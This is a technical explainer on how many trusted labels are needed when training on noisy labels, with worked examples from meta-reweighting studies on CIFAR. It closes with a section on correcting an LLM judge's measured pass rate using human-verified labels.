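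Using noisy labels instead of trusted ones reduces precision. In the earlier model of wrong signs, the number of examples needed was (1.645 s/μ)². Multiplying the mean score μ by 1 − η while the spread s stays the same multiplies that number by 1/(1 − η)². With ten classes and 40% of the labels wrong, η is 0.44 and the factor is 3.2, so about 320 noisy images would give the same precision as 100 trusted ones. The running dataset has more than enough noisy images for this. If 90% of the labels were redrawn, the factor would be 100.

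The table gives average accuracies over five runs. In the flipped rows, each class's wrong labels go to two other classes.

| Dataset, with 40% noise | 1,000 trusted images, usual loss | 1,000 noisy images, usual loss | 1,000 noisy images, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 90.35% | 88.80% | 90.80% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 70.39% | 62.95% | 70.76% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped | 87.04% | 87.92% | 85.38% |
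| CIFAR-100, flipped | 57.38% | 56.46% | 57.41% |

With uniform noise, which the proof covers, verifying the 1,000 labels brought no benefit. With flipped labels, the errors no longer cancel, and the proof applies only to an average over all the ways of choosing the wrong classes. Images with noisy labels still did nearly as well as trusted ones. The gap was clearest when all the mislabeled images from a class were given the same wrong label. At a 30% noise rate on CIFAR-10, using noisy labels with the robust loss was 2.3 points worse than using trusted ones.

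Ghosh and Lan also measured how often a correctly labelled training image got a larger weight than a mislabelled one. With 40% flipped labels on CIFAR-100, this happened in 60% of pairs when the weights were learned using trusted images, and in 90% when they were learned using noisy images and the robust loss. But accuracy was almost identical. They found that the robust loss gave most images similar weights, so its better ranking had little influence on training.

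These results mean that verified labels add little to Meta-Weight-Net, not that they have no value. The method only learns a curve from loss to weight. Under label noise that curve mostly slopes downwards, and a rough signal is enough to learn that shape. If a team has already verified 1,000 images, it can use images with noisy labels to set the weights and save the verified ones for fine-tuning or testing.

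### When a noisy validation set misleads

In 2025, Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to label correction. Their method starts with a network pretrained on the images without using their labels. It randomly splits the noisy data in half, fits a simple linear model to one half, and compares the model's predictions with the recorded labels in the other half. It changes the labels in the first half to reduce the disagreement, then splits the data again and repeats.

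As the previous section mentioned, label correction needed about 1,500 to 3,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images to do as well as this. Half of the CIFAR-10 training set is 25,000 images, so if the comparison used the usual split, one trusted label was as useful as about 8 to 17 noisy ones. This somewhat overstates the usefulness of noisy labels, because after the first round the validation half includes labels that the method has already corrected. Still, the noisy labels cost nothing extra, and a team that can afford only a few hundred trusted images may get better results from this method by using noisy labels instead.

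Wang and colleagues justify the approach with a theorem: the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels is also the one that best predicts the true labels. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- For every true class, the true label is the one recorded most often.
- The chance of each mistake depends only on the true class and not on the individual image.
- A perfect classifier exists, so the image always determines the true label.

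Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier scores only 60% on noisy labels in the running example, but no other classifier scores higher.

The first assumption can fail even when the noise rate looks moderate. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and annotators label 60% of the cats as dogs and 10% of the dogs as cats. The noise rate is 35%, lower than in the running example.

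| Classifier | Agrees with recorded labels | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | (40% + 90%)/2 = 65% | 100% |
| Always answers "dog" | (60% + 90%)/2 = 75% | 50% |

The useless classifier scores ten points higher on the noisy validation set. Adding more noisy data would only make the estimate of that false advantage more precise, but a few trusted labels would reveal the problem. If a team verified 65 randomly chosen cats, the chance of finding fewer than half of them mislabelled would be about 5%.

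The second assumption fails for the blurred cats from the earlier example, most of which carry the label "dog". Across all the cats, the true label is still the most common. But a perfect classifier matches only 600 of the 1,000 recorded labels, while one that classifies every blurred cat as a dog matches 900.

The third assumption matters when an image is ambiguous. Suppose a photograph has a 55% chance of showing a cat and a 45% chance of showing a dog, and annotators record a fifth of all cats as dogs but never make the opposite mistake. The chance that the recorded label is "cat" is then 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%, so the best guess for the recorded label is "dog" even though the animal is more likely to be a cat.

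Noisy validation sets probably failed in the language experiments because they contained the same input-dependent errors as the training data. For example, a rule that labels reviews containing "beautiful" as positive makes the same mistake every time a review mentions beautiful scenery in a dull film.

Human errors in image labels also depend on the input, but the method of Wang and colleagues still reached 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors. On Clothing1M it reached 76.0% without any verified images, against 75.8% for meta label correction, which uses them. The noisy validation set does not account for all of this accuracy, because the method also selects labels that look reliable and learns from the remaining images without their labels. With 80% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, removing the correction step lowered accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.1%.

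### Choosing a set that looks clean

Another way to avoid verification is to use training examples whose labels look right as the trusted set. These are usually the examples with the lowest loss, because networks learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. However, these pseudo-clean sets aren't random samples. Images with a low loss are usually easy ones, such as a sharp photo of a cat, so the set provides little information about the images where mistakes are common. If the network has learned to call blurred cats dogs, a blurred cat labelled as a dog also has a low loss and can enter the set with its wrong label.

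Wang and colleagues tested three selection rules against a random noisy set, using the same correction method for all. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 training labels that were correct afterwards. The noise had flipped labels to similar classes.

| Validation set | Uniform, 50% | Uniform, 80% | Flipped, 20% | Flipped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 92.0% | 74.4% | 91.9% | Failed |
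| Label agrees with similar images | 93.3% | Failed | 93.7% | 82.7% |
| Confident member of a cluster | 89.8% | 84.3% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Random noisy images | 94.3% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 93.0% |

The random set was best in every column, although far more of its labels were wrong. For this method, a representative sample with many errors was better than a biased sample with few.

Pseudo-clean sets can work much better than this. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* tests a method that trains the network on CIFAR-10 for 10 passes, then selects 1,000 low-loss images in every further pass. With 40% uniform noise, three versions tested with restricted access to verified data reached 80.23%, 90.78% and 91.24% accuracy, against 91.58% with 1,000 verified images. Averaged over two datasets and two rates of uniform noise, the weakest version was 11 points behind the verified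 set, and the other two were within about a point of it. Their results were less stable, though, with a margin of 1.42 points on the 91.24%, compared with 0.17 for the verified set.

A selection rule has to keep the classes balanced. If a network learns lorries quickly and cats slowly, the 1,000 images with the lowest loss may include hundreds of lorries and hardly any cats. Taking the 100 lowest-loss images from each recorded class prevents this with no extra work. It doesn't make the selected cats typical of all cats, or help if most images recorded as "dog" are really cats.

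Avoiding verification may also save closer to 100 labels than the usual 1,000, since the same method reached 91.07% with only 100 verified images and 40% of labels flipped.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

The discussion so far has assumed that the noisy labels are free. A team that starts with unlabelled data has to pay for both noisy and trusted labels, so it needs to know how many cheap noisy labels are worth one trusted label.

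If the errors are purely random, there is a simple estimate. With two classes and a share ρ of the labels wrong, a noisy label points the right way with probability 1 − ρ and the wrong way with probability ρ. The average signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, so by the same reasoning as before it takes about

1/(1 − 2ρ)²

noisy labels to match one verified label. That is 2.8 at a noise rate of 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Noisy labels are the better purchase when a verified label costs more than that many times as much.

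This rule fails when errors follow a pattern. On the business reviews tested by Zhu and colleagues, the labeling rules were right about 73% of the time. If their mistakes had been random, the 30,400 noisy labels would have been as useful as about 6,600 verified ones. Yet direct fine-tuning on 20 verified reviews, ten per class, beat COSINE, which had all the noisy labels and used the same 20 reviews to choose its settings. Pretraining explains how 20 labels could be enough to learn the task, but the fact that the noisy labels did no better suggests that many of their errors followed a pattern.

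*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this tradeoff by fine-tuning pretrained language models on two-class text tasks with a limited labelling budget. It found three regimes: one where it was best to buy many low-quality labels, one where it was best to buy fewer high-quality labels, and one where a mixture gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than either kind alone. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt also improved fine-tuning at the same budget, which again suggests that labels work partly by bringing out what the model learned in pretraining.

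The table compares three ways to spend $1,000 on labels for a two-class task, where a noisy label costs $0.10 and a verified label costs $1. It converts each purchase into the equivalent number of verified labels, assuming random errors.

| Purchase | 20% of noisy labels wrong | 40% of noisy labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 noisy | 3,600 | 400 |
| 8,000 noisy and 200 verified | 3,080 | 520 |
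| 1,000 verified | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The noisy labels are better value up to a noise rate of about 34%, and the verified labels are better value above that. The mixture is never the best option, because this calculation adds the two kinds of label together and leaves out any use that only verified labels have.

Suppose that most of the errors are random but that 5% of the examples belong to a group like the blurred cats, where 80% of the noisy labels are wrong. The model will learn the wrong answer for that group however many noisy labels the team buys. A random sample of 200 verified examples would include about ten from the group, and about eight of those would contradict the noisy labels. At a noise rate of 20%, the mixture gives up about 14% of the value in the table to get this evidence and a way to choose settings without relying on the noisy labels. That is a good trade for most teams,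 especially if nobody knows in advance whether the errors follow a pattern.

None of the three purchases includes a test set. Verifying another 1,000 examples to measure the finished model would double the cost.

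## How a very small trusted set does harm, and how to detect and prevent it

A very small trusted set can produce such poor weights that the finished model is less accurate than one trained without the set. Whether a result counts as harm depends on the comparison. If reweighting does worse than ordinary training on the noisy labels, the weights made the model less accurate. If it does worse than a robust method that needs no trusted labels, the team didn't need to buy them. If it does worse than fine-tuning on the trusted labels, the team should have used them for that instead.

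Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting* that the answer can change with the type of noise. They mislabelled 60% of CIFAR-10's training images and used 50 trusted images, an average of five per class, to weight each training image separately.

| Method | Uniform noise | Errors sent to one wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.74% | 40.24% |
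| Fine-tuning on 50 random trusted images | 78.46% | 23.07% |
| Reweighting with 50 random trusted images | 73.56% | 76.02% |
| Reweighting with 50 selected trusted images | 80.36% | 80.88% |

Wu and colleagues don't define the base model, but it is probably ordinary training on the noisy labels. With uniform noise, reweighting with randomly chosen trusted images scored 4.2 points below the base model and 4.9 points below fine-tuning. When the errors went to one wrong class, the same number of images raised accuracy by 36 points. The wrong label is then more common than the right one, so almost any correct evidence helps. Under uniform noise the right label is still the most common, so poor weights can do more harm.

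Several different faults can cause such a loss, and they call for different remedies.

### Weights that stop filtering

One such fault is overfitting the trusted set. The 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which gave the earlier formula for how quickly weights separate right labels from wrong ones, also covers what happens afterwards. It has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Every training image has its own weight between 0 and 1, which carries over from step to step. If u is the model's prediction minus the label, one step changes the weight of image i by roughly

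αη u_i Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) u_j,

where the sum runs over the trusted images, α and η are the step sizes for the weights and the model, and K measures how similarly two images affect the model's parameters.

At the start, the model predicts 0 for every image, so u_i u_j is 1 if the two labels match and −1 if they don't. K is positive for two images of the same class and negative for two images of different classes. Every trusted image therefore raises the weights of correctly labelled images and lowers those of mislabelled images, until they reach 1 and 0 respectively.

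The weights then stop changing while the model learns only from the correctly labelled images. Its errors on the trusted images also shrink, because those images resemble the ones it is learning from.

This success eventually weakens the filter, because the update contains the trusted errors u_j as a factor and fades as they approach zero. Small approximation errors that the analysis could ignore until then become as large as the signal, and the weights can drift. The theorem then no longer guarantees that mislabelled images won't regain weight, though it doesn't prove that they will.

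The proof requires a very wide network, small training steps and classes that K separates perfectly. Zhang and colleagues partly relax the last condition but warn that the weight updates are easier to disturb when the trusted set is small.

Their condition for the filter to fail suggests that small sets reach the drift sooner. It compares the approximation error with

γ Σ_j |u_j|,

where γ is the minimum similarity within a class. With 10 trusted images instead of 1,000, this sum reaches a given level while the average error per image is still 100 times as large. If the trusted errors halve with every pass through the data, that happens about seven passes earlier. But this is an inference, not part of the theorem. The proof treats the size of the trusted set as fixed, and the approximation error may also grow with the number of trusted images, which would cancel the difference.

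A team can check this by planting errors. In the running example, it could pick 100 training images at random and change each recorded label to a random different class. About 96 of the new labels would be wrong, and the noise rate would rise by only about half a point. The team then trains with 10, 50 and 200 trusted images and records the average weight of the planted errors after every pass. If the inference is right, that weight will fall and then rise again, and the rise will start earliest with 10 trusted images. Random errors are easier to detect than plausible ones, such as cats labelled "dog", so it is worth planting some plausible ones as well.

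Late training can do serious harm even with a fairly large trusted set. Zhang and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net with 2,000 trusted images and reported its accuracy after its best and last training passes. The table also includes Co-teaching, which needs no trusted labels and has two networks give each other low-loss examples.

| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Meta-Weight-Net, best pass | Meta-Weight-Net, last pass |
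|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 20% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, 50% | 78.2% | 83.3% | 85.6% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent, 40% | 85.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform, 20% | 58.7% | 63.4% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform, 50% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 58.2% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, class-dependent, 40% | 42.7% | 47.7% | 53.4% | 45.3% |

Meta-Weight-Net beats both baselines in every row at its best pass, but by its last pass it loses to Co-teaching in every row and to ordinary training in all three CIFAR-10 rows. Zhang and colleagues don't state which pass the baseline figures come from, so the comparison with the last pass may be too harsh. Regardless of the baselines, Meta-Weight-Net lost 4.5 to 11.7 points by training too long.

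An older result is consistent with this. *Understanding why generalized reweighting does not improve over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies networks large enough to fit every training example. According to Zhang and colleagues, it shows that a broad class of reweighting methods has the same tendencies as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss, and may not improve on it.

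A small weight can delay the memorisation of a wrong label without preventing it. Suppose an image's error shrinks by 10% per step when its weight is 1, and no other image affects that error. After 44 steps, the error is down to 1% of its starting value. With a weight of 0.01, the error shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes about 4,600 steps to fall that far. If the weight is exactly zero, the image never affects the model.

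Zhai and colleagues assume that every weight settles above zero, and they leave out the influence of a trusted set. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, mislabelled images reach a weight of exactly zero, so the two results don't conflict. If those images regain some weight during the drift, Zhai and colleagues' argument starts to apply and the network can slowly memorise them. Meta-Weight-Net's curve can approach zero but never reaches it, which fits its decline late in training.

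A trusted loss that stays near zero while the loss on other verified images rises is a sign that the trusted set is doing harm. The simplest remedy is to stop training before that rise. A team can also set very small weights to exactly zero, or freeze the weights once the trusted loss has levelled off.

Another option is to use a signal that doesn't depend on the trusted loss. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing images by the features in the network's last hidden layer and favouring those whose labels match the labels of the trusted images they most resemble. This comparison remains informative after the model has learned the trusted labels. With 50% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the method reached 87.0%, slightly above Meta-Weight-Net's best pass. Both methods used the same number of trusted images, so this result doesn't show that the comparison works with 20.

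*CLID-MU* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the model without using labels. It measures how far the relationships between images in the last hidden layer differ from those in the final output, because wrong labels tend to make the two disagree. The paper uses this measure to guide the weights and reports that it closely follows the model's performance. A team with no labels to spare might therefore try using it to decide when to stop training.

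### Missing, unbalanced and unusual examples

If the trusted set has no images of a class, the method lacks evidence about that class and can also give its training images negative alignment scores. Suppose a ten-class model gives every class a probability of 0.1, and consider only its last layer. A trusted image and a training image with the same label contribute 0.90 times their similarity to the alignment score. If the labels differ, they contribute −0.10 times their similarity. In many networks, the features are never negative, so these similarities are positive, and a training image whose label is missing from the trusted set gets a negative score.

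If the trusted set contains no cats, every trusted image lowers the score of every training image labelled "cat", whether the label is right or wrong. All of those training images get a weight of zero, and the model stops learning the class. Even one trusted cat can prevent this for the cats that resemble it closely enough. The chance of missing a class follows from the earlier formula. The problem is easy to detect because the total weight of the training images with that label falls close to zero.

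An unbalanced set can mislead in a similar way. Take two equal classes, cats and dogs, with a similarity of 0.9 within a class and 0.7 between classes, and a model that still predicts 0. With three trusted cats and seven trusted dogs, a correctly labelled cat has a score of

(3 × 0.9 − 7 × 0.7)/10 = −0.22.

If the trusted set has too many dogs, a correctly labelled cat loses its weight, while a cat labelled "dog" gains some. In this model, ten trusted images give both classes the right sign only if there are exactly five of each, which happens in 25% of random draws. With 100 trusted images, the chance of getting both signs right is about 81%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. A trained model can partly correct for the imbalance, so the problem is worst early in training. Choosing equal numbers per class, or giving each class the same total weight in the trusted loss, avoids the problem.

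Balanced classes can still leave gaps within a class. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 points in four clusters at the corners of a square. The upper two clusters are green and the lower two red. They used 600 points for training, flipped 60% of those labels and set the weights with six trusted points. With six random points, the model was 56.3% accurate, barely better than guessing. With six points chosen by their method, it reached 92.0%. (The paper's introduction gives 62.9% and 87.1% for the same example.)

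The illustration is an unusually difficult case for random selection. With two classes and 60% of labels flipped, the noisy labels favour the wrong colour, so only the trusted points can show which colour is right. If the clusters are the same size, six randomly chosen points miss at least one cluster 62% of the time. The figures also come from a single illustration, not an average over many draws.

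Their method aims to pick trusted images that will move every training image's weight firmly towards 0 or 1. It works as follows:

1. Train with a few randomly chosen trusted images and save the model at several points.
2. Compute part of each training image's gradient from these saved models, using only the part that doesn't depend on the label.
3. Group the images into as many clusters as there are new labels to buy, giving more influence to images with large gradients.
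4. Verify the image closest to the centre of each cluster and set the weights with the results.

The simpler version uses only the last layer and prepares the gradients in about three minutes, while a version that samples other layers takes 2.5 hours. They were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, at 80.15% and 80.36%.

The selected images helped most with difficult training images. On handwritten digits with 80% noise, reweighting with random trusted images gave a correctly labelled image more weight than a mislabelled one in 92% of pairs. Among the 1,000 images nearest the boundary between classes, this fell to 59%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The two versions of the selection method reached 78% and 85% on these same images.

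The choice of trusted images also matters most when there are very few of them. On CIFAR-10 with errors sent to one wrong class, 20 trusted images gave 78.95% accuracy when chosen by the simpler clustering method and 66.15% when chosen because the model was confident about them. With 50 images, the accuracies were 81.76% and 81.57%. On CIFAR-100 with human labeling errors, clustering was only about 1.3 points better than the best alternative.

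Verifying the images the model is least sure about can work worse than verifying random ones, because uncertain images are often unusual. With 20 trusted digits, it gave 76.38% accuracy, compared with 85.67% for random ones. Selection can also fail when too many of the chosen images are similar. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that fills the trusted set automatically with training images that look correctly labelled. Choosing only the images with the highest total alignment gave 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, because many came from the same region of the data. Choosing images so that each training image had at least one close match in the trusted set raised accuracy to 89.3%.

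Hoang and colleagues also tested how few trusted images per class are enough for Distill, a method that changes labels as well as weights. With a small network, accuracy rose from 76.8% with one randomly chosen trusted image per class to 86.7% with five. With a much larger network, it rose only from 93.2% to 94.5%. The number of trusted images needed to represent a class therefore depends on the network as well as on the data.

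Unequal class sizes make this harder. Hoang and colleagues list results for Ren and colleagues' reweighting method on correctly labelled CIFAR images, with the largest class 10, 50 or 200 times the size of the smallest. Reweighting was worse than ordinary training in three of the six comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.0 points, and better in the other three, by up to 4.1 points.

Wu and colleagues got better results when the labels were correct and the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Random trusted images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.45% to 65.96%, and selected ones raised it to 68.18%. When they also mislabelled 40% of the images, accuracy fell to 27.3% for the base model, 29.32% with random trusted images and at most 28.44% with selected ones. If class sizes shrink by a constant ratio from one class to the next, as is usual in this test, the smallest class makes up about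 0.2% of the data. A random draw of 110 images, the number they used, would miss that class 78% of the time. Searching for rare classes by their recorded labels is a safer start than random draws or clustering.

### Too little data left

Reweighting can also pick only correctly labelled images and still do harm. Suppose it gives equal weight to 500 of the 6,000 correctly labelled images in the running example and none to the rest. The noise rate among the images in use is zero, but the effective sample size is

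500² / 500 = 500.

The method has removed 4,000 wrong labels, but also 5,500 correct ones. For a network that starts from random parameters, losing the correct labels can do more harm than removing the wrong ones does good. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on only 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images was 21 points less accurate than one trained normally on the whole set with 40% uniform noise. A pretrained network would lose less accuracy from having fewer images.

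Counting the images with a positive weight can hide the problem. If the other 5,500 correctly labelled images each had 2% of the weight of a single favoured image, the count would be 6,000, but the effective sample size would be only 741.

For methods that compute new weights for every batch, the effective sample size should be calculated from each image's total weight over many passes. Random weights give a batch of 100 images an effective sample size of about 32, but different images get the large weights each time. After 50 passes, the totals are nearly equal, and the effective sample size is about 96% of the dataset. Concentrated weight is worrying when the same few images get it in every pass.

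In the running example, ideal weights would give an effective sample size of 6,000. As a rule of thumb, a value of 9,900 means the weights have little effect, and a value below about 3,000 is a reason to investigate. The effective sample size doesn't show whether the method chose the right images, since 500 mislabelled images would give the same value as 500 correct ones. Calculating it for each recorded class is also useful, because the total can be high even when one class has only 20 effective examples.

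One remedy is to give every image a small share of the total weight. If the method spreads 10% of the weight evenly over all 10,000 images and the rest over the 500, the effective sample size rises from 500 to 610, and wrong labels get 4% of the weight. An even split raises it to 1,739, but wrong labels then get 20%. Recovering much of the lost data this way therefore lets a lot of the noise back in. Every mislabelled image also gets a positive weight, so the network can eventually memorise it. A more varied trusted set addresses the cause, because correctly labelled images often lose their weight when no trusted image resembles them.

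### Wrong labels in the trusted set

One wrong label is 0.1% of the evidence in a trusted set of 1,000 images, 10% in a set of 10, and all the evidence about a class with only one trusted image. Suppose the only trusted image of a cat is labelled "dog". Training images of cats labelled "dog" will match it, while those labelled "cat" won't. If 400 of 1,000 cat images in the training data are labelled "dog", the reweighting method may keep those 400 and drop the 600 correctly labelled ones.

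Having ten trusted cats gives some protection against a wrong label among them, but less than you might expect from a nine-to-one majority. By the earlier calculation, a matching label adds 0.90 to a score early in training, while a different label subtracts only 0.10. Nine correctly labelled trusted cats therefore subtract 0.90 from the score of a similar cat labelled "dog", and a single trusted cat wrongly labelled "dog" adds it back. The score of a correctly labelled cat falls only from 9.0 to 8.0, so most of the damage comes from letting in cats mislabelled "dog".

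A small trusted set is likely to contain wrong labels unless someone checks them carefully. Even the majority votes that Wei and colleagues collected were wrong about 9% of the time. At that rate, a set of 10 labels has a 61% chance of including at least one error.

Large trusted sets can tolerate many errors. Under uniform noise, the 1,000 noisy images that Ghosh and Lan used lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 points on CIFAR-100 with the usual loss. Hoang and colleagues found that, at 80% noise, 20% to 45% of their automatically chosen trusted labels were wrong late in training. Their method still reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.7% for Distill with verified images. On CIFAR-100, it reached 74.7%, compared with 75.5% for Distill.

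These results are weak evidence about a fixed set of 10 images. Ghosh and Lan used a hundred times as many, and Hoang and colleagues kept choosing new ones during training, so a wrong label didn't have to stay in the set. Hu and colleagues also warn that robust losses and automatically chosen sets become unreliable when the errors depend on the input.

A team can measure the risk by changing one trusted label to a wrong one and retraining. If accuracy falls by more than it normally varies between runs, a single annotation mistake could cause a similar drop.

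To find existing mistakes, the team can calculate each trusted image's alignment with the other trusted images of its class. If the value is negative, a second person should label the image without seeing the first label. If both people agree, the image should stay, since it may be a rare but correct example that the set needs. This check doesn't work with only one trusted image per class, so such a set needs two independent labels for every image.

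### Splitting 200 labels

The last fault doesn't change the model but makes it look more accurate than it is, which can hide all the other faults. Suppose a team uses the same 200 verified images to set the weights, choose among 20 settings and report the accuracy. The best score would be too high by chance, as in the earlier example of 100 models. If every setting had a true accuracy of 80% and the errors were independent, the best score would be about 85%. The real exaggeration could be larger, because the weights were also fitted to these images.

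The table compares ways to divide the labels. The margins are 95% margins for a model with a true accuracy of 80%.

| Plan | Set the weights | Choose settings | Test | Margin of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed in advance | 100 | 0 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| Three separate parts | 80 | 40 | 80 | 8.8 points |
| Five rounds, settings fixed in advance | 160 in each round | 0 | 40 in each round, 200 in total | About 5.5 points |

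Forty images are too few to choose settings well. In the earlier example of comparing two models, a test this small would raise the standard error from 1 point to 5. That is enough to rule out a setting that fails badly, but not to rank several reasonable ones. It is usually better to fix the settings in advance, or to choose them with a noisy validation set if the label errors look random enough.

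Five rounds make the best use of 200 labels, at the cost of more training. In the running example, with 20 verified images per class, the procedure is as follows:

1. Remove all 200 verified images from the noisy training data, so that the model can't memorise their original labels.
2. Divide them into five groups of 40, with four images from each class in every group.
3. Set the weights with four groups, train the model and test it on the fifth.
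4. Repeat until every group has served as the test once, then combine the 200 results.
5. Test fine-tuning on the same groups, and test one ordinarily trained model on all 200 images.
6. If reweighting wins, train the final model with all 200 trusted images.

The combined result describes the average model trained with 160 trusted images, so it slightly understates what 200 should achieve. Any decision about when to stop training must also be based on the four groups in use, not the test group. Keeping images out of the training data can also lower accuracy slightly. When Hoang and colleagues did this with the candidates for their trusted set, accuracy fell by about 2%, which they attribute to having less training data and fewer candidates. Removing 200 images from 10,000 should lower accuracy by less.

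Even this plan can detect only fairly large differences. In the same example, 200 images give a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 4.2-point loss that Wu and colleagues found with random trusted images would be slightly less than two standard errors. A team with 200 labels should therefore keep the simpler method unless reweighting leads by about 5 points or more.

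## How many human-verified labels are needed to correct an automated grader's average

Verified labels can also correct a measurement. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers are acceptable. Its staff can check a few hundred answers by hand, while a language model can quickly grade 10,000. This model is an automated grader, often called an LLM judge, and its grades are noisy labels.

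The transition matrix from earlier still describes the errors, but it now has only two rows, one for acceptable answers and one for unacceptable ones. Its diagonal entries are the grader's sensitivity (the share of acceptable answers it passes) and specificity (the share of unacceptable answers it fails). The errors can still depend on the input, for example if the grader favours long answers.

Nothing about weights carries over. The verified labels are used to estimate the grader's bias, not to train anything, so there are no weights to overfit. The team doesn't need to know which of the 10,000 grades are wrong, only roughly how many errors there are in each direction. It can also calculate and report a margin of error for the bias estimate, whereas a poor set of weights can do damage that nobody notices.

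### From a raw pass rate to a corrected one

Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers and p the share that the grader passes. The grader passes some acceptable answers and, by mistake, some unacceptable ones:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to automated graders. The formula requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1, which means the grader has to be better than chance.

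Suppose the grader passes 70% of the answers and has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8. The corrected rate is 0.5/0.7, or 71.4%. Of the 10,000 answers, about 7,143 are acceptable, and the grader fails 714 of them. It also passes 571 of the 2,857 unacceptable answers. These errors nearly cancel, so the raw rate is only 1.4 points too low.

The same grader does much worse on other chatbots. If 90% of a chatbot's answers were acceptable, the grader would pass 83% of them, and if 30% were acceptable, it would pass 41%. Its raw rate is too high when the true rate is below two thirds and too low when it is above. Grading more answers doesn't reduce this error. With 10,000 grades, the 95% margin around the 83% is only 0.7 points, while the actual error is 7 points. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, intervals around the raw rate almost never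 contained the true rate, except at a few values where the grader's mistakes happened to cancel. Intervals around the corrected rate contained it close to 95% of the time.

The grader's errors also distort comparisons between chatbots. If this grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both chatbots, a 10-point improvement appears as 7 points. If the rates differ, it can show a difference that doesn't exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that statistical tests on raw grades produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of false positives is highest when the grader and the human raters agree almost perfectly. This may be because a very consistent grader has little random scatter, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

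### When 100 human labels are better used alone

In practice the team has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from verified answers, and errors in these estimates affect the corrected rate. The delta method approximates the effect by asking how much θ changes when each estimate changes slightly. Write J for sensitivity + specificity − 1. The corrected rate changes by 1/J for each unit of change in p, by (1 − θ)/J for each unit of change in the specificity and by −θ/J for each unit of change in the sensitivity. Squaring these and multiplying them by the variances of the three estimates gives

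Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of machine grades, q₀ and q₁ are the specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of verified answers that are truly unacceptable and truly acceptable. Each of the three terms has the same form as the squared standard error given earlier for an error rate. The first term approaches zero as the number of machine grades grows, but the other two shrink only with more human labels.

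In the example, 50 verified answers of each kind and unlimited machine grades give a standard error of 0.049. If the team had simply averaged human labels for 100 randomly drawn answers, the standard error would have been √(0.714 × 0.286/100), or 0.045. So using the 10,000 machine grades made the estimate slightly less precise, mainly because dividing by J², which is 0.49 here, roughly doubles the variance.

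A better grader reverses the result. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 and the true pass rate is the same, the standard error falls to 0.026. A team using only human labels would need about 294 to match that.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats averaging the same number of randomly drawn human labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and its grades are unlimited, both must be above 85.4% when half the answers are acceptable. The requirement rises to 87.1% in the running example and to 92.9% when nine in ten answers are acceptable. Graders therefore have to be most accurate when failures are rare, as they are in most products ready for release.

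Real graders are often not accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' responses and vote for the better one. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the grader.

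The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the win rates of six models, with 10% of the human votes as the verified set. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of repetitions, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models whose win rates differ by a few points.

### Choosing which answers to verify

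An equal split between acceptable and unacceptable answers is rarely the best one. In the example, 78% of the variance comes from the sensitivity, because most answers are acceptable and an error in the sensitivity affects all of them. Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of roughly

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)),

using rates from a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind. That gives 62 acceptable and 38 unacceptable answers, and lowers the standard error from 0.049 to 0.047. A simple random draw would contain about 71 acceptable answers and also give 0.047.

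The random draw is also easier, because finding 50 unacceptable answers takes about 175 random checks. The average of those 175 human labels would have a standard error of 0.034.

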